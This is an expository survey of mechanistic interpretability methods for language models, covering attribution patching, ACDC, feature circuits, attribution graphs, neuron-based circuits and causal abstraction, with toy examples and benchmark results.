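The straight-line estimate can also miss an effect completely. In the three-feature network, B = max(0, A − 1) and C = 2B, so raising A from 0 to 3 raises C from 0 to 4. But at A = 0, small changes to A leave B at 0, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. The same problem occurs when a value has saturated, so that small changes to it no longer matter but a large one would.

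Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at N points between the two values:

IE(a) ≈ (1/N) Σₖ ∇ₐm(a_clean + (k/N)(a_patch − a_clean)) · (a_patch − a_clean), for k = 1 to N.

With N = 10, the points for A are 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 2 at the seven points above 1 and zero at the other three, so its average is 1.4 and the estimate is 4.2. Marks and colleagues also used ten points. They found that the single-gradient estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers.

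### From nodes to edges

A node's indirect effect includes everything that happens downstream of it. To score the edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d, Marks and colleagues multiply three quantities:

IE(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u_patch − u_clean).

If patching raises u by 4, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 0.6, the effect of the edge from u to d on m is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. This is the change in m when d is given the value it would have if u were patched, while everything else that takes u as input still receives the clean value.

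Some features affect others both directly and through an intermediate component, so measuring the direct effect requires subtracting the indirect one. In the cancelling example, B = 2A + noise and C = 3B − 6A + noise, so the total derivative of C with respect to A is 3 × 2 − 6 = 0. Subtracting the 6 that passes through B leaves the true direct effect, −6. But Marks and colleagues discard nodes with small effects before they score edges. If C were the output, A's total effect would be zero, and they would discard A before scoring its edges.

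The edge score also misses some computational dependencies. If u strongly affects d but d doesn't affect the choice of verb, the score is zero.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) had already applied gradients to the connections between attention heads and perceptron layers. Its method, EAP, scores each edge by multiplying the change in the value the edge carries by the gradient with respect to that value, then keeps the highest-scoring edges. EAP-ig adds the averaging step.

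### ACDC and PC

ACDC, the pruning algorithm from earlier sections, patches edges without using gradients. It starts with every connection the architecture allows and works backwards from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one by one, replacing each edge's value with its value from a corrupted input. If the output distribution moves away from the full model's by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge and continues with the smaller graph.

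PC also begins with a full graph and deletes edges, but the reason for a deletion is different.

| | PC | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | Every pair of variables | Every connection in the architecture |
| Reason to delete an edge | The two variables test as independent | Patching the edge barely changes the output |
| Data | Recordings | New runs with altered values |
| Source of the arrows' directions | Colliders and further rules | The order of computation |

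Unlike PC, ACDC works when effects cancel. In the cancelling example, patching either of C's incoming edges changes C, so ACDC keeps both. ACDC also works when relationships are deterministic, because patching can separate values that always move together in recordings.

Redundancy causes trouble for both. In the "A or B" network, suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. When ACDC patches the edge from A to the output, the output doesn't change because B is still 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Patching the edge from B now changes the output, so that edge stays. If ACDC had tried B first, it would have kept the edge from A instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports one real case where the order of the edges affected the result.

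ACDC can also delete a real dependency that doesn't affect the output. In the rival three-feature network, A determines B but B has no effect on C. ACDC deletes B → C and then A → B, because changing B doesn't affect the output.

On GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for a task in which the model must name a year later than a given one. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with hand-found circuits. EAP recovered the edges better on two of them and used a fraction of the computation.

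Despite that success, EAP's estimates can be inaccurate. On a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large. Running ACDC on the graph EAP had pruned worked better than EAP alone.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues built feature circuits for four sentence types:

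| Sentence type | Example | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

Sparse Feature Circuits measured a circuit's faithfulness by replacing every node outside it with that node's average value. It did this only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier features mostly respond to particular words. On average, fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits destroyed performance on the task. These counts favour features somewhat, because each error node is a whole vector but counts as one node.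 Leaving out the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance.

The paper's most detailed example is the circuit for agreement across a relative clause. It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, because Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep it readable. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause and carry the subject's number to that position. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares much of this structure.

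The faithfulness test supports the choice of nodes more than the edges, as with CircuitLasso's circuits in GPT-2 small. The evidence for the edges is the gradient calculation, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because the gradient comes from the model's own computation. Exact patches of individual edges would test them more directly.

### Removing gender with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues also introduced SHIFT, the method that CircuitLasso was compared with for removing gender from a classifier. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The third column would ideally be 50%, which would mean that the classifier's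 output reveals nothing about gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data. This is strong evidence that people can recognise and remove features the classifier relies on, but, like CircuitLasso's results on this task, it is not evidence about the edges.

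### How the methods rank

*MIB* compares circuit methods in two ways. It measures their AUROC (higher is better) on a model trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. It also extracts circuits of many sizes from natural models, plots faithfulness against size, and measures the area between that curve and a perfect score of 1 (lower is better). The table gives some of the results.

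| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-ig, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-ig, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
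| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

EAP-ig with averaging over inputs did best overall across the benchmark's tasks and measures. Marks and colleagues' version, which averages over activations, was close behind.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. MIB suggests this may be because exact patching was run on fewer examples, since it is slow, or because the effect of patching one edge does not predict the effect of patching many at once.

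Information flow routes is the only method in the table, apart from random scoring, that doesn't estimate the effects of interventions. It draws an edge when one component's output closely resembles another's input. It ranked the known edges as well as one version of EAP-ig. CircuitLasso similarly did about as well as EAP-ig on small compiled tasks. But the circuits from information flow routes reproduced the natural models far less well than those from EAP-ig. On Llama-3.1's indirect-object circuit, information flow routes scored 0.84, worse than random. The comparison slightly favors the gradient methods, because the benchmark evaluates circuits with the same kind of patch that those methods estimate.

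*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark and reports improvements from combining methods. Averaging the scores of four methods worked well for finding components that help with a task. Another team resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose effect kept switching between positive and negative. Its circuits matched or slightly beat EAP-ig on the indirect-object task, but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where EAP-ig scored 0.14.

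The circuits in this benchmark consist of attention heads, perceptron layers and neurons, so the rankings may not hold for edges between autoencoder features. In MIB's separate test of how well methods locate a given concept, autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

### The choice of the other input

A patching effect compares two inputs, so a different patch input can give a different circuit. A feature that responds to the word "teacher" in either form has the same value in both sentences, so patching it does nothing, even if the model needs it to recognise the subject. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs can also change the circuit. If the clean input to the "A or B" network is 0 and the corrupted input is 1, patching either edge changes the output, so ACDC keeps both edges instead of one.

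ACDC recovered the two compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from corrupted inputs.

Defenders of patching can reply that the patch input partly defines what the circuit is meant to explain. If a researcher replaces a name with a random one, for example, the circuit shows how the model prefers the right name to a random one. MIB therefore fixes the patch input for each prompt, which makes comparisons between methods fair, but its circuits still describe only the contrast between the prompt and that patch input.

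Circuits also change with the choice of prompts, even when the type of patch stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. When they resampled the prompts and extracted circuits again with EAP-ig, an average of 56% of the edges found in either of two circuits appeared in both. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

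Part of this instability may reflect real differences between circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded agreement prompts. The wordings fell into two groups, and their circuits overlapped a lot within each group but almost not at all between groups. Averaging over both groups would blend two mechanisms into one graph.

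Another part comes from the estimate. EAP-ig gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. The same paper weights each gradient by the actual change in that step:

Σₖ (∂m/∂a at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ).

Circuits from this version were at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-ig, and often more so.

### States the model never enters

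Patching can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a layer whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the disc's edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside. They found that several common methods, including autoencoder reconstruction, shift activations away from their natural distribution.

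The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the patch may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often successful interventions depend on abnormal activity in later neurons. They repeated successful interventions on four language models while restricting later neurons to the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer collapsed, the intervention had depended on abnormal activity. With standard interventions, the preference collapsed in at most 0.8% of successes, and in 0.0% for subject-verb agreement.

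These results are reassuring, but the check misses almost all false successes of one kind. Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in the models, so they knew which successes were false. The check caught 80–94% of the false successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, as in the disc example. Liu and Chen patched whole activation vectors or chosen directions, not autoencoder features. Patching one feature while leaving the rest unchanged is more likely to create an unnatural combination.

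### A replication on GPT-2 small

Even correct edges may not explain much to a human reader. In a LessWrong post, David describes applying the method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small to try to explain individual predictions completely. For each of five prompts, David looked at the feature with the largest effect on the prediction. Only two of these features clearly promoted the word the model ranked first. One was for closing brackets after "Copyright (C", and the other was for "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the".

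The edges leading into those two features did not help. For both predictions, two of the three strongest upstream features had no clear meaning, and the third was for casual exclamations.

David used only five prompts and a strict standard. For example, after "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames of various Michaels, which is close to "Jordan". David also used a single gradient per feature instead of an average over ten points. The result is therefore weak evidence that the edges were wrong, but it shows that a graph of estimated effects can be unreadable. David concluded that autoencoders trained on one location at a time are too local, and that a useful circuit needs features that span layers.

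### Deleting features for single words

An edge between two features matters little if the model's output depends on neither of them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to a single word, for which the expected effect of deletion is clear. They deleted such features in 208 layers, counting each combination of model and autoencoder separately. In 178 of those layers, this lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than deleting comparable features did.

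Most effects were small. Deleting a feature for a number lowered the number's logit by 0.52 on average, but for ordinary nouns the average was 0.06. Deletions in early layers mainly disrupted later layers, and deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

The results also depended on the autoencoder. With LlamaScope, a collection of autoencoders for Llama models, 96–98% of deletions barely changed the layer's own ranking of the word, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With GemmaScope, the figure was 62–91%. Differences between the language models could explain this gap, but two kinds of autoencoder trained on the same Gemma models also gave different effects for features of the same word. An edge that passes a patching test with one autoencoder may therefore have no equivalent in another.

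### The patch that separates the two networks

Setting B by hand let us tell whether C depends on B, as in the three-feature network, or directly on A, as in its rival. Patching does the same, but uses a value that B takes on another input. For example, if A = 3 is the clean input and A = 0 is the patch input, we run the network with A = 3 but give B the value it has when A = 0.

| Run | A | B | C in the first network | C in the rival |
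|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with B patched | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The indirect effect of B on C is −4 in the first network and 0 in the rival, so only the first has an arrow from B to C. Attribution patching gives the same result, because the gradient of C with respect to B is 2 in the first network and 0 in the rival. Patching A would not distinguish the two networks, because C falls to 0 in both.

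No natural state separates the two networks, so here an analyst can't answer the objection about unnatural states by avoiding them altogether.

The same patch also identifies which member of the larger family C = ReLU(t(2A − 2) + (1 − t)2B) the network computes. With A at 3 and B at 0, C equals 4t. If C is 2, then t is ½, and the network gives A and B equal weight in computing C.

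## Attribution graphs: reading edges from the weights

Patching B revealed t by forcing the network into an unusual state, but we can also read t from the weights, without any recordings or interventions. The second layer multiplies A by 2t and B by 2(1 − t), so the weights show that the first network computes C from B and the rival computes it from A.

Reading a language model's weights is harder. One autoencoder feature usually affects another through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so no fixed weight links the two features. In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) got around this by replacing the neurons with features and calculating the weights between those features.

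### Transcoders and the replacement model

Whereas an autoencoder reproduces its own input, a transcoder predicts a perceptron layer's output from the layer's input. It uses a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, as a neuron does.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers. Leaving out offsets, the features of layer ℓ have activations

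a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The predicted output of layer ℓ's perceptron adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Training penalises errors in every ŷ(ℓ) and the use of many features.

Substituting these predictions for the perceptron layers gives a replacement model. With a transcoder of ten million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

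To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold.

### Calculating an edge

Let a_s be the activation of a source feature s, d_s(ℓ) the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t the vector that a target feature t uses to read the residual stream. The edge from s to t is

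A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t.

The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target reads its input. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a vector travels from the source's token to the target's through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. J(ℓ) leaves out paths through other features, so w measures only the direct effect, and an opposing indirect path can't cancel it.

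For example, suppose the residual stream has two entries and the target reads with the vector (0.6, 0.8). Feature F, at the same token, has activation 3 and writes (1, 0). Its weight is 0.6, so its edge is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Feature G, at an earlier token, has activation 4 and writes (0, −0.5). An attention head gives that token an attention weight of 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged. G's weight is therefore 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.8 = −0.2, and its edge is 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8.

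The edges add up to 1.0, which is the target's value before the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the target is active. Halving F reduces its edge to 0.9 and the total to 0.1, which switches the target off.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand.

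Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group. Another path runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

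Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features before testing the groups on the real model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

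The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, but weaker evidence of how much the model relies on that route in normal use, because the interventions were strong. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values, not just to zero.

### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from errors, with more weight on influential nodes, so a node still counts in part when only some of its input comes from errors. For the 18-layer model, typical replacement and completeness scores were 0.61 and 0.80 with the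 cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with separate transcoders for each layer. Pruning lowers the scores further. Reducing one graph from 236 nodes to 55 cut its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

To test the edges, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between calculated influence and measured effect was 0.72. The correlation used absolute sizes, so an effect with the wrong sign could still count as agreement.

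Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the experimenter measures a target feature by applying the transcoder's encoder to the altered residual stream. With attention frozen, a direct edge is therefore almost certain to pass the test. Ameisen and colleagues say the informative part is whether effects further along a path appear as predicted.

A harder test is to disturb the original model and the replacement in the same way and compare how their internal states change. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

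Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, including the Dallas example, come from that quarter.

### Errors and attention

An error node affects other nodes but has no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

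Freezing attention also keeps the graph from showing why the model attended to a particular token. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it.

Because of this gap, a graph can miss the main step. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user expressed a harmful purpose. Features for harm and refusal together reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A graph with frozen attention would treat the altered attention pattern as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since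 introduced a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds those interactions to the graphs.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a correct answer may depend on a feature being off. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that known names suppress.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An edge's weight depends on the prompt through the source's activation and the attention patterns. But part of the weight is the same on every prompt. This part, called a virtual weight, is the product of what the source writes to a token's residual stream and what the target reads from it.

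A graph of virtual weights would cover all prompts, but it would be full of misleading edges. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some nonzero weight. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Large weights can be interference too. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

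Their partial remedy brings observational data back in. They multiply the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by

E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

which is the average activation of i, weighted by the activation of j. The result is zero for features that never fire together. Unfortunately, it is also zero when i always switches j off, so the correction can delete a real inhibitory edge. It can also exaggerate an accidental one. In the French example, Y and Z often fired together because of a shared cause, so even a small accidental weight between them would get a relatively high score.

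### Two networks with the same graph

A replacement model can reproduce every layer's output perfectly and still compute it differently from the original network. Suppose the residual stream of the three-feature network starts with A, the first layer adds B = max(0, A − 1), and the second adds C = 2B. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers with a single feature, F = max(0, A − 1), which writes B in the first layer and C in the second. The sparsity penalty favours this solution over separate features for B and C.

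The same transcoder also fits the rival network, in which C comes directly from A. Both networks therefore get the graph A → F → C, which is wrong for the first because it omits the step from B to C. The graph has no error nodes from which the analyst could notice a problem. Its edges come from the transcoder's weights, and training fitted those weights to recordings that aren't enough to distinguish the two networks.

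An intervention can still distinguish the two networks if it stops at the right layer. Suppressing F only in the first layer sets B to 0, the same change we used to distinguish them in the previous section. Suppressing F in both layers sets C to 0 in both networks. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, but they would not find the difference here that way.

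They describe a possible real case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1. The merged graph is much easier to read, but its structure is wrong if the model works through those steps.

### The same circuit in ordinary neurons

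Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids this problem, because their weights belong to the model. It also removes the need to train a transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes roughly 3,800 hours on an H100 chip for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Arora and colleagues calculated edges between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their graphs need no error nodes, because the neurons don't have to be reconstructed. The method still freezes attention and normalisation and replaces each neuron's nonlinearity with a linear approximation, so the edges may not predict the effect of a large change.

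About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's performance on the subject-verb sentences from the previous section. Neuron circuits looked much less sparse in earlier work, partly because it counted the entries of a perceptron layer's output, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The edges were less sparse, and the graph needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness.

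Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Steering each of the six groups except the one for the word "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Across 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

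The same outline appeared in two models and with two kinds of unit, which is encouraging. The two results are not fully independent, though, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups to look for.

### How many jobs a neuron has

In late 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, strengthened the case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He cautions that the figure is preliminary and depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

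*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tests a related claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" perceptrons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Neuron graphs of larger models may therefore include a smaller share of the neurons but be harder to read.

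Neurons also look simpler when researchers examine their outputs instead of the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a Llama neuron that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

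### Which graph there is to recover

The "John" neuron shows how the choice of unit changes the graph. It is one node in a graph of neurons, with incoming edges from both contexts. A dictionary might split it into one feature for hacking tools and another for the Gospels, each with its own incoming edge. Both graphs could describe the model accurately, but the structural Hamming distance between them is undefined because they have different nodes.

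When nodes are dictionary features, their number also depends on the dictionary's size, because features split as the dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so "say during" is represented by several nodes instead of one.

Neurons are a more stable choice. They don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, and researchers can follow the same neuron through further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. But even a neuron may be more than one unit. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two internal signals, each positive or negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) notes that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions.

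Interference is also a problem when the nodes are neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not into the neurons. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which affect later layers through a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Their output directions must overlap, so almost any neuron has some nonzero weight to almost any later one. The weights give the exact strength of each connection, but an analyst still needs recordings or interventions to find out which connections matter.

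## Causal abstraction: testing a hypothesised algorithm by swapping internal values

With neurons, autoencoder features and transcoder features, a researcher collects the units first and interprets them afterwards. In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down a small algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, then guesses which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables and tests the guess by intervening on the network.

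### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. This algorithm is itself a structural causal model, called the high-level model. The hypothesis also includes a location where the network is supposed to store S, such as a group of neurons in the second layer.

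To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the values of those neurons with the values they take on another input, the source. This kind of activation patching is called an interchange intervention in causal abstraction. The hypothesised algorithm predicts exactly what the network should output after the swap.

Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and some of its neurons' values on the base input (1, 2, 3) are replaced with their values on the source input (4, 6, 9). If the neurons hold x + y, the output should be 10 + 3 = 13. If they hold y + z, it should be 1 + 15 = 16, and if they hold x + z, it should be 13 + 2 = 15. One swap can therefore distinguish three hypotheses about the same neurons. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compared hypotheses like these, layer by layer, in a GPT-2 small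 model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. We can test the three-feature network and its rival against the hypothesis that the network computes M = max(0, A − 1), stores it in B, and outputs 2M. A has four values, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. In the first network, swapping B gives the predicted output for all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 100%. In the rival, swapping B changes nothing, so the output is right only when the base and source have the same value of B. This is true of 6 of the 16 pairs, so the IIA is 37.5%.

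Someone who only checked whether B contains the value of M would find it in both networks. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* criticises probing, which trains a small model to read a variable from the activations, because a probe can succeed even if the network never uses what the probe reads.

### Learning a rotation

A network need not store each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs:

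H1 = 0.94 X1 − 0.34 X2, H2 = 0.34 X1 + 0.94 X2, O = H1 + H2 − 1.8.

The network answers "true" when O is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that H1 stores the first input and H2 stores the second. The table tests H1 with (0, 1) as the base, so the algorithm should answer "true" whenever the source's first input is 1.

| Source | Predicted answer | O after swapping H1 | O after swapping Y1 |
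|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | −0.86 | −1.20 |
| (0, 1) | false | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| (1, 0) | true | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | true | −0.26 | 0.08 |

Swapping H1 gives the wrong answer in the last row, because H1 also contains some of the second input. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the IIA is 15/16, or 94%, but a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

The last column uses a different coordinate. The weights that produce H1 and H2 rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating back gives

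Y1 = 0.94 H1 + 0.34 H2 = X1, Y2 = −0.34 H1 + 0.94 H2 = X2.

Swapping Y1 while keeping Y2 fixed gives the right answer for all 16 pairs. The network stores the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't match its neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It multiplies the activation vectors of the base and source by a rotation matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back before the network finishes its run. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Grant and colleagues describe DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the original version, the researcher chooses k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns k, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

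Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both contain matching objects or neither does. For example, the answer for "circle, circle, square, triangle" is "no", because only the first pair matches. A small trained network solved the task perfectly, and DAS located both comparisons inside it with an IIA of 100%.

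DAS also reached 100% IIA on a language task where a model judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But further analysis showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. The hierarchical-equality network represented the comparisons without the objects, a difference that IIA alone did not reveal.

### Searching for arrows or for variables

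DAS searches a network for the variables in a causal graph that someone has already proposed, so it can't discover a graph that nobody has thought of. Causal discovery algorithms do search for the graph, but they need to be given the variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, note that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Even for exclusive-or, they counted 56 different formulas that use AND, OR and negation to a depth of three.

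A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret, because the hypothesised algorithm may be wrong or the search may have missed the right subspace. A high IIA can be misleading, because a flexible enough search may find variables that fit the algorithm's causal graph whatever the network computes.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates whose values can be swapped. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, allowing any invertible map makes every algorithm for a task match every network that solves the task.

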